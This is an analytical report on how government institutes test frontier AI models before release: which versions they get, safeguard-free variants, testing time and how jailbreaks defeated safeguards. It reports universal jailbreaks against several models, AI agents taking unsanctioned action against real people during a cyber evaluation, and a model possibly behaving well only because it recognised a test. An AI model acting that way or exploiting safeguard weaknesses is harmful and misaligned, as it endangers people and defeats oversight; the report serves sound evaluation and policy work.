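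Going from three successes to six looks like a doubling, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that the two checkpoints are equally good and that the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts. The chance that the older checkpoint would get three or fewer of them is

(10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

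The four numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to give it zero, one, two or three successes, and the denominator is the number of ways to place nine successes among twenty attempts. An equally large gap in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, about 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

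The 95% confidence intervals are correspondingly wide, from 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint's true success rate and from 26% to 88% for the newer one's. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 60%, the institute would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

The Cooling Tower range adds some evidence, but the institute did not publish how many attempts it made in April. If it made ten and all failed, the improvement from zero successes to three has a p-value of about 0.21. On the same assumption, a single exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold.

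The comparison also requires that the models were tested under the same conditions. The token budget seems to have been the same, because the institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in April and "up to" 100 million in May. A different budget could have changed the scores a lot, since they were still rising when the models reached the limit. The institute did not say in May whether it had kept the same prompts and scaffolding or altered the ranges.

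Other scores from the institute changed that spring. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gave GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while the institute's May figure was 3 of 10. The Decoder labelled the OpenAI model in the May results "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the institute may have tested a different variant by then. On expert-level hacking tasks, Mythos Preview scored 73% in the institute's first post and 68.6% in Yellow's account of the GPT-5.5 test. The institute may have changed the tasks or settings, or the results may have varied between runs.

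The newer checkpoint is probably better. The main evidence is that it completed a range that no model had completed before. The size of the improvement is unknown, and the 6 out of 10 result does not show that ability doubled. Neither of the institute's posts specifies which checkpoint Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing were using. If they had moved to the newer one by May, the April results understated the capability of the model they were using.

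### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

The UK institute knew that the safeguards for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had changed, but it could not check the final version. Its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests. The jailbreak got the model to give prohibited help with every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks using tools.

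OpenAI then updated its safeguards. The institute said a configuration issue had prevented it from verifying the final version's effectiveness, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The Decoder reported that the issue was in the deployed version. If that is right, customers may also have been using misconfigured safeguards. If the issue affected only the copy that OpenAI had set up for the institute, customers may have been well protected, but the institute had no way to see that. The brief public accounts do not show which of these happened.

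OpenAI described the safeguards released with GPT-5.5 as its strongest set to date. The institute's findings don't contradict this, since a company's strongest safeguards can still have a flaw. But the public has the institute's evidence that an earlier configuration failed and only OpenAI's claim that the final one works better. A second test after the configuration issue was fixed would have helped much more than a longer first test.

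### The "bait-and-switch" argument

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, warned of this problem before either joint report existed. After speaking to dozens of people who work on AI testing, its researchers argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that government institutes were vulnerable to a "bait-and-switch" dynamic.

The institutes test models, while the public uses products built on them. The argument is that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version in a product that serves billions of people.

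The "bait-and-switch" argument does not depend on a deliberate trick, although the term normally implies one. A developer that keeps improving its model until launch produces the same mismatch in good faith. None of the cases above shows a developer deceiving the testers. The institutes knew they had an early version of o1 and disclosed it. Still, a developer that wanted a reassuring result on dangerous capabilities would have a reason to offer a weak early checkpoint, and testers would find it hard to prove this motive.

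One reply is that late checkpoints are often close to the final model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, sent developers a questionnaire, and its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes OpenAI's answer that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints of its o3 model and final launch candidates. Providing both is good practice because assessors can then measure how much the model has changed, though this is OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also said that the UK institute had received an early version of o3's safeguards. A checkpoint's closeness to the final model matters less for testing safeguards, because a filter can change completely in an afternoon while the weights stay the same.

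Testing early versions also gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, an advantage that the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument leaves out. A jailbreak discovered a month before launch can lead to a better filter. If testers see only the final version, on the day before launch, their results apply to the released product but come too late to improve it. A developer can avoid this trade-off by supplying an early version for finding faults and the launch candidate for checking the repairs, as OpenAI says it did with o3. With GPT-5.5, the second check failed.

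Testing can also continue after release. In the Sonnet report, the two institutes wrote that they planned more extensive tests after deployment, "as enabled by their agreements" with the companies. OpenAI has described its work with the UK institute on safeguards against biological misuse as an ongoing collaboration not tied to one launch. The May test of Mythos Preview shows why continued testing is useful, since without it the institute would still be relying on the April scores. But a later test cannot undo harm that users have already done, and the developer still decides whether testers get more access than ordinary customers.

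These replies weaken the argument against capability tests more than the argument against safeguard tests, because a safeguard test of a configuration that has since been replaced mainly produces a list of weaknesses to check again.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted legal powers to compel access to models and to block unsafe releases. Those powers alone would not ensure that the launch version is tested, since a company could comply by handing over an early checkpoint. A law would also have to require access to the launch candidate and define which later changes need a new test. Defining those changes would be difficult, because requiring a new test for every system prompt edit would prevent OpenAI from repairing a faulty policy quickly, while exempting all edits would let a developer loosen the policy the day after passing.

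A more modest rule would require developers to give testers a dated list of the checkpoint, system prompt, filters, tools and token budget being tested, and a second list at launch. Testers could then see what had changed and decide what to test again. The rule would not cover changes that other companies make when they build products on the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute was also worried about these changes, and the developer may not know about them.

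## Versions with the safeguards removed

Even if a developer gives testers the exact checkpoint it plans to release, they may be unable to measure what the model can do, because it refuses dangerous requests. Refusals, which are successes in a test of the customer version's safeguards, usually count as wrong answers in a capability test and look like inability.

### How refusals lower a capability score

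Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share s of those it attempts. If testers count refusals as failures, the measured score is

(1 − r)s

With r = 0.4 and s = 0.7, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Out of 100 tasks, the model refuses 40, attempts 60 and solves 42. Someone who saw only the 42% would rank it below a model that never refuses and solves half the tasks.

Testers who have counted the refusals can divide the 42% score by the 60% of tasks the model attempted, which gives 70%. That figure is the model's ability on the whole set only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. This is doubtful, because developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, which may be harder than the rest. Without that assumption, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 40 tasks it refused, so testers know only that its true score is between 42% and 82%.

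In the 2024 tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK AISI gave the model harmful tasks that required several steps with simulated tools, and graded how well it carried them out. US AISI and UK AISI reported that the model complied with 12.9% of the tasks and scored 5.8% overall. Under a jailbreak, it complied with 84.4% and scored 70.6%. Correcting the first score for refusals by dividing 5.8 by 12.9 gives about 45%, far below what the model could do. The tasks it accepted without the jailbreak may have been atypical, or there may have been too few of them, which the institutes warned could make that score noisy. They also described the score on fully compliant answers as stable with and without the jailbreak, so the 12.9% may include some partial compliance.

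Refusals are at least easy to count. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) notes that a model trained to be harmless may also hedge its answers on worrying subjects. Hedging lowers s without raising r, and testers could easily mistake a vague answer for a lack of knowledge.

Testers could instead measure capability by jailbreaking the customer version, but this takes time, and the jailbreak may make the answers worse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. Anthropic scored the answers by how many useful details they contained. Added up over the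 eight questions, the average scores of the jailbroken answers were about 69% of those from a helpful-only model. Participants moved on once they had a passing score, which accounts for part of the gap.

Some jailbreaks reduce a model's performance little or not at all. One that the UK institute used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet left its accuracy on harmless science questions almost unchanged, at 60.1% compared with 60.6% without it. The institute used those questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and it listed better measurement of harmful answers as future work. A helpful-only version makes that measurement much easier, because testers can ask it and the jailbroken model the same harmful question and compare the answers.

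### Helpful-only models, switched-off filters and classifier access

| What the developer supplies | What testers can learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Customer version with all safeguards on | How much harmful help a user could get | Whether the model lacks an ability or is withholding it |
| Normal model with its classifiers off | How well the trained refusals work alone | The model's full capability, since it still refuses |
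| Helpful-only model | Something close to full capability, and what an unguarded answer contains | How much of that capability customers could reach |
| Access to the classifiers' scores or reasoning | Where the filters are weak and how close a request came to being blocked | How long an attacker without this information would need |

Switching off the classifiers changes the system around the model but leaves the model's training intact, including its training to refuse. OpenAI ran its own evaluations of GPT-5.5 Instant this way, on the base model "without system-level safeguards". A helpful-only model is trained differently, so it may also differ from the released model in ways unrelated to refusals.

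Official descriptions often don't distinguish clearly between the two kinds. NIST's statement that developers frequently supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards" could refer to either. If the testers received a normal model with its filters off, the factor (1 − r) still applies to their capability scores. Publishing the refusal rate next to each score would largely resolve the ambiguity, whatever the developer called the version.

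Testers also need to be able to switch off one safeguard at a time. Suppose trained refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, and a classifier tested separately stops 95%. If the two fail independently, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of harmful requests get through, or one in 200. But attacks that beat the refusals may also tend to beat the classifier, in which case far more requests will get through. Testers can find out whether this happens by attacking each layer alone and then both together.

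For a closed model, only the developer can supply any of these versions, because testers with API access can't remove the safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, which is why Anthropic's safeguards report lists a thief making a "safeguard-free version" among the threats. Testers of a model with openly published weights can legally do the same without asking permission.

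### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1

The UK institute tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In the model card, Anthropic said it had used "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals for its own capability tests. It did not mention giving the institute a way to do the same.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from this that the institute "only got maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The post contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testing groups turn its safety filters down or off. The inference is plausible, but it relies on what the model card left out, and the card gave the institute's test only one sentence. Shallow access would have mattered most for questions about weapons because, by Anthropic's account,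 the model refused enough of the clearly harmful ones to make it much less useful for them.

The joint test of the upgraded model that autumn was more informative because US AISI and UK AISI reported capability and safeguards separately. The US institute's biology tests covered practical laboratory research but not weapons knowledge, so the model was less likely to refuse. The safeguard tests didn't need a helpful-only version either, which suggests that the institutes didn't have one, though they may have used one without mentioning it.

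The safeguards did badly against jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the model's answers to the US institute's harmful requests got the lowest of five grades for helpfulness. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half got one of the top two grades. The UK institute used a jailbreak it had developed for the previous Claude model, and the new model complied with 77.8% of the requests in one set at the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

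In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested only the capabilities of o1. The early version they received lacked some of the planned protections, so a safeguard test would have revealed little about the product. Their absence may have made the version better suited to capability tests, but the institutes did not describe it as helpful-only.

### The 2025 collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of much deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic gave both government bodies several early versions of these classifiers, and the two bodies tested successive versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. It also supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could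 develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Testers used helpful-only variants as a benchmark for capability and for how harmful an answer was. They could also see the classifiers' scores directly, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with the UK institute. From May 2025, the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only variants with "certain guardrails removed", and switched off particular protections on request. It also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts.

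The institute could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which are models that watch conversations for dangerous content. This reasoning shows why a monitor did or didn't flag content, which helps testers find holes in the filter. VentureBeat described this as access to ChatGPT agent's own internal reasoning, which would help testers understand the agent, but OpenAI's account mentions only the monitors' reasoning.

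The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to some by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining its classifiers. Some faults were in the product's configuration, which could let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testers would have missed these if they had examined only the model and its classifiers, so the complete product needs testing even when its parts have performed well in tests.

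Anthropic reported that the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. The company restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because patching only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. Another was recent enough that Anthropic was still using it to improve its defences. The company didn't say how many vulnerabilities the testers found or which government body found each one.

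The US centre got its best-known result from that summer by attacking the released version of ChatGPT agent, without needing a version with the safeguards removed. Early access had helped it understand how the system worked. The centre found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

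The companies are the main source for nearly all of this. UK AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST (2025) did much the same two weeks later. The companies are unlikely to have invented or badly distorted anything, since the government bodies endorsed their accounts. But the companies chose the examples and had little reason to publicise a weakness they couldn't fix.

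According to OpenAI, the UK institute thought the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI inferred that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. That seems reasonable, but it was not tested, because the testers' accounts were exempt from bans.

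OpenAI pointed out that real attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning or switch off account bans, so some of the failures the institute found would be much harder for them to discover. A jailbreak that takes government testers ten hours with privileged access might take an outsider far longer. But attackers have as long as they like after release, and only one has to succeed and share the method. These tests are therefore better for finding weaknesses to fix than for estimating how quickly someone will break the released product.

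Both companies said deeper access made the testing more effective. Neither compared testers who had the access with testers who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The access very likely does help, because an attacker who can see which defence stopped an attempt will waste less time than one who sees only a refusal.

### What developers supplied in 2026

By 2026 the US centre was treating safeguard-free versions as a normal part of its work. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the centre would study such versions to understand models' "unmitigated capabilities". The UK institute ran its agent tests, published in August and September, with classifiers off.

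System cards increasingly separate tests of capabilities from tests of safeguards. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI listed cyber evaluations by both government bodies under capabilities and gave safeguards their own section. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the UK institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and "monitorability", roughly how easily an overseer can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI put these under the heading of undermining safeguards, a risk that comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from a malicious user.

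The safeguard results for GPT-5.6 were less encouraging than those in OpenAI's 2025 account. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a cybersecurity vendor, Penligent, in its summary of the system card. The jailbreaks worked in long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking performance intact. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

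OpenAI said it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. It spent the equivalent of over 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Outside testers still kept finding more, which suggests that fixing individual jailbreaks had not removed the weakness behind them. The 2025 work concerned biology, so the contrast with it doesn't prove that OpenAI's safeguards got worse. Hacking is probably harder to filter, since a defender looking for flaws in a network makes many of the same requests as an attacker.

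The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

### Theft, misuse and accidents

Developers have good reason to be careful with these versions, because anyone who stole a helpful-only model would get everything the safeguards are meant to withhold, and the developer could not get the model back. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent system card describes extra security controls meant to reduce the risk of a bad actor stealing a helpful-only version.

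Testing over an API leaves the weights with the developer, which removes much of this risk. Developers also use helpful-only models in their own evaluations, so the helpful-only version exists whether or not testers see it. Giving testers access mainly adds the risk that somebody misuses a tester's account.

Anthropic considered a closely related danger in its 2025 safeguards report. It lets some customers use models without the real-time classifiers, and it examined whether an attacker could get approved for this access or steal an approved customer's access key. The company judged this unlikely because it vets these customers, monitors their use, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements. It could apply the same controls to a government tester.

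OpenAI went further in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer high-risk hacking requests that have both defensive and offensive uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reported that only members of a vetted security programme could use it. A company that sells such a model to approved customers can't easily argue that giving it to a government institute is too risky. It would have a stronger argument for withholding a fully helpful-only model, which would also answer questions about biological weapons.

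Testers respond to these worries by saying they can't do the job otherwise. UK AISI called the in-depth access it received from both companies "necessary to carry out this work". High refusal rates support this claim for capability tests on dangerous subjects, because a model that often refuses can score low even if it is capable. For tests that rarely trigger refusals, such as ordinary software engineering, the customer version may be good enough.

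The risk of accidents is harder to dismiss, because government testers have had one. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. A testing firm's misconfigurations also contributed to the incidents that led to Anthropic's July halt.

The danger that a helpful-only model will break into other systems depends heavily on the kind of test. A model that answers chemistry questions in text has no tools to do so. But if an agent has hacking software and its network isn't properly sealed, there may be nothing left to stop it once its filters are off. A developer could therefore reasonably supply the model for question-and-answer tests straight away and hold back the agent until the testers had shown that their network was sealed.

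## How long the testers get

Even with the right version and its safeguards off, testers can miss a lot if they get the model only a few days before launch. In their 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI described their testing time only as "a limited period of access". They expected users, who would have longer, to get better performance out of the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly than they had. They wrote that more time, more resources and more varied agent designs would support firmer conclusions.

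### Published windows

Some developers have since given figures. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them from system cards and testers' reports up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. The list includes these windows for government testers:

| Model and launch date | UK institute | US centre |
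|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Access from 22 September; less than a week to evaluate | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 8 days from 13 November | One week, including at least 2–3 days of adversarial testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | One week |

All three are Anthropic models, probably because Anthropic discloses so much. The OpenAI testing periods in the table were all for private testers, so the table isn't evidence that other companies give governments more time. It also leaves out the months of ongoing work on safeguards that both companies described in 2025.

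These windows are still very short. The UK institute has estimated that even its lightest tier of testing, which is automated, takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The UK institute had less than a sixth of that time to test Opus 4.6. However, the code does not govern the institute's tests, and the institute could probably reuse much of its work on Opus 4.5 from ten weeks earlier.

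In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the longest continuous access that each company had given any outside tester before release. OpenAI had given more than two weeks and up to three for GPT-5, Google more than three weeks and up to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. The comparison had no figure for Anthropic. The figures come largely from the companies' own survey answers, and none is specific to government testers. Google and xAI did not name their testers. OpenAI's range includes the three weeks that METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, spent on GPT-5, so it may describe METR's access.

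According to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that the newspaper had eight sources and that the cut affected both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. None of these accounts singles out government testers. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

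METR's testing times partly support the newspaper's report. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and seven with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. But it spent two to three weeks on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released the same month as the newspaper's report, and three weeks on GPT-5. OpenAI's disclosed testing periods therefore seem to have grown again, at least for METR, though they stayed far below six months.

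### What testers lose

The UK institute prepares its tests before a model arrives but finalizes the prompts, tool setup and model settings once it has access, because these depend on how the model behaves. A short access period mainly cuts the work that testers can't do in advance.

That work includes trial runs, which the two institutes used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fix faults that might have limited the model's performance. They still found a few bugs in the scored tasks during the final review. Testers who skip these steps may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the real problem is a broken tool.

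Short testing periods also make elicitation worse. The AI Security Institute has said a key question is how much effort to spend tailoring its methods to each model when time is limited. Testers in a hurry may have to reuse prompts they tuned for an older model, which can make the new one look weaker in comparison.

Repeated attempts matter because a model may succeed only some of the time. Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026. If its true success rate was 30% and the institute had made only three attempts, the chance of all three failing would have been about 34% (0.7³). The institute might then have reported that the model couldn't finish the attack.

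The number of attempts testers can make depends on the developer's usage limits as well as the time available. Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had higher limits than ordinary customers but still faced caps, such as a maximum number of tokens per day. The institute's attempts with Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens each. Under a hypothetical cap of 200 million tokens a day, ten attempts of that size would take five days.

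Expert review is harder to speed up because it needs people. The UK institute's experts usually try each scenario only once even under normal conditions, so with less time they would have to drop scenarios. An uplift study with human subjects is hardly possible in a week.

Sometimes a tester stops without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop and decided not to provide a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February.

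Retesting after a fix comes last, so it is the easiest step to skip when time runs short. The UK institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended on 20 or 21 November, a Thursday or Friday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Unless the institute had shared findings along the way, Anthropic had at most one full working day to fix a problem and have the institute retest the model.

An equally short window can be more useful if it ends earlier. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also spent eight days testing two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI published the system card on 23 April, which left two weeks to act on the results. The drawback is that the model may have changed more by launch.

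### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Some risks show up in only a small share of runs. In July 2026 the UK institute found an unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Suppose a model takes such an action with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs show none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the behaviour occurred in 8.2% of runs, testers would miss it about 42.5% of the time with ten runs and about 8% of the time with 30. They would need 36 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurred in only 1% of runs, they would need 299.

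A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

This example illustrates sample size and does not describe an actual testing window. Testers can do many runs in parallel, so a week may be enough for hundreds of short ones. Real runs also aren't fully independent. If a model misbehaves only in certain tasks, 30 runs of a different task won't reveal the misbehavior, and designing the right task may take longer than running it.

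### Why companies want short tests

In early 2024, companies wanted to know how long the UK institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found faults, according to Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, citing the Financial Times. Their complaint about time was reasonable, because a company can't plan a launch around a test of unknown length. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies.

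The government told the Financial Times that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and expected them to act on any risks "ahead of launching", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. The institute published its time estimates later, around the end of its first year.

The larger objection, that testing delays releases, shaped the US executive order of June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, each phoned the president and argued that even a voluntary 90 days would slow American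 companies relative to Chinese ones. National security officials had wanted the longer period, and OpenAI supported the original order.

Anthropic's release dates show why 90 days worried companies. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. If each model had needed a 90-day test before release, testing of Opus 4.6 would have had to begin before Opus 4.5 was on sale.

That burden is smaller if only exceptional models need the full period. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks understood the order to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not incremental versions. He also called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases. If he is right, avoiding delay is a poor reason to give testers only a few days with a model that is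 a large advance.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is about the same as the European code's minimum. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework that followed the order covers only hacking tests. It therefore gives biology testers no extra time. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed adding federally funded research centres as assessors, and acknowledges that this would take extra time. Unless the centres worked alongside the agencies, they would use up some of the 30 days.

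Developers could also lengthen the testing period, without delaying the launch, if they gave testers access at the same time as staff. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 had finished after the model was broadly deployed within the company. With earlier access, testers could use the extra time for trial runs and save the final days for the launch candidate.

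### Testing after release

Testers who work after release have no launch deadline. They can repeat a run hundreds of times, examine the finished product and see how it performs in real use. They can also retest a model when its risks may have changed. The AI Security Institute suggests doing so when a developer adds tools or lets customers fine-tune the model, and when outsiders discover a better way to build agents or get around safeguards.

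However, a finding made after release usually has less influence. Before launch, a developer with a bad result can postpone the release, restrict it or strengthen a filter, though this takes some time. Afterwards, it may have to withdraw a product that customers rely on and admit that its own tests missed something. People may already have misused the model, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, described the UK institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 as the loss of "the testing window before release", and later access could not fully replace it.

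Late findings about safeguards lose less of their value than late findings about dangerous capabilities, because a developer can often repair a filter or a security flaw without withdrawing the model. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT agent within one business day. A dangerous capability is harder to deal with, because the developer must either rely on safeguards to contain it or restrict who can use the model.

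Governments can still intervene late, as the US government did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. That intervention required an export control order, which neither testing body can issue.

A staged launch gives testers more time before most people can use a model, and makes it easier to act on a late finding. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations at the US government's request. OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. If testers find a serious problem at that stage, the developer has to withdraw the model from around 20 organisations instead of millions of users.

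## Hosting, engineering help and inside information

Testers can underestimate what a model can do even when they have the right version and plenty of time. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so testers depend on the developer for a working connection, a high enough usage limit, and most of what they know about how the model works.

### Connections, formats and usage limits

In their 2024 tests of o1, US AISI and UK AISI used software that ran the model as an agent in a loop. The software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in a virtual computer and added the result to the next message. This only works if the model writes its commands in a format the software can read.

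The early version of o1 had trouble with exactly that. Suppose a hacking task takes 30 commands and the model garbles 5% of them at random. If one garbled command ends the attempt, the chance of getting through all 30 is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The model would then fail about four times in five even if it knew how to do every step. If the software reports the error and lets the model try again, a garbled command uses up only one message. The US hacking test allowed 100 messages per attempt, which would leave about 95 useful ones for a 30-command task. The institutes' published scores for o1 therefore depend on the error recovery they added.

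A company's engineers know which format they trained a model to use. Testers who don't know the format have to find it by trial and error, and may not notice if they get it slightly wrong. The institutes warned that their agent software might suit some models better than others for reasons unrelated to ability.

An unreliable connection has similar effects. If the developer's server drops out at step 25 of a 32-step attack, testers may have to discard the attempt. If they mistake the dropout for a failure by the model, its score falls. Hosting problems can also hide faults by preventing a test. In April 2026, a configuration issue stopped the UK institute from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

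Testers also use a model far more heavily than most customers do. In the US hacking test, each model attempted each of 40 tasks ten times, with up to 100 messages per attempt, for a maximum of 40,000 messages.

| US hacking test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |

If a usage cap had allowed only one attempt per task, the institutes would have scored o1 about ten points lower, and its lead over the other models would have been half as large. Testers' own budgets also limit testing. The two institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they acknowledged that this might understate what the models could do.

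### Hidden reasoning and facts about the model

A model's chain of thought may show why it failed a task and whether it recognised a test and changed its behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception, might have done the latter. If the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested, it may not behave as well in ordinary use.

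Testers can't assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer, though. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that when language models are asked to explain their decisions, their explanations tend not to match how they made them. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may be more informative than an explanation given afterwards, but it could still leave out what mattered. For blocked requests, signals from the safeguards are useful in much the same way, as the 2025 work with classifier scores suggested.

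Testers who don't know how a model was trained can overestimate or underestimate its abilities. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers. If the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses before training, the model will probably do badly on virology, but someone who can fine-tune it might restore some of that knowledge. Testers can check for this if they know what the developer removed. Otherwise, they could easily report a low score as a lasting limit.

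Reading the system prompt can also help testers tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because it was instructed not to answer.

Government testers can use the company's own test results to check their setup. If the model scored 70% when the company ran a similar test and 50% when the government testers ran theirs, the testers should look for a fault in their own setup before publishing. Some companies offer a weaker substitute for these results. OpenAI gave METR, the non-profit tester, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could have inferred from this that it probably hadn't missed something OpenAI had found, but could not use it to check OpenAI's methods.

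### What company engineers contribute

Fine-tuning is one reason testers want to talk to the people who built the model. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs carefully configured code and settings, which developers often choose after weeks or months of experiments. Testers with one week can't repeat that work. If they choose poor settings and the model doesn't improve, they may conclude that it has no hidden ability.

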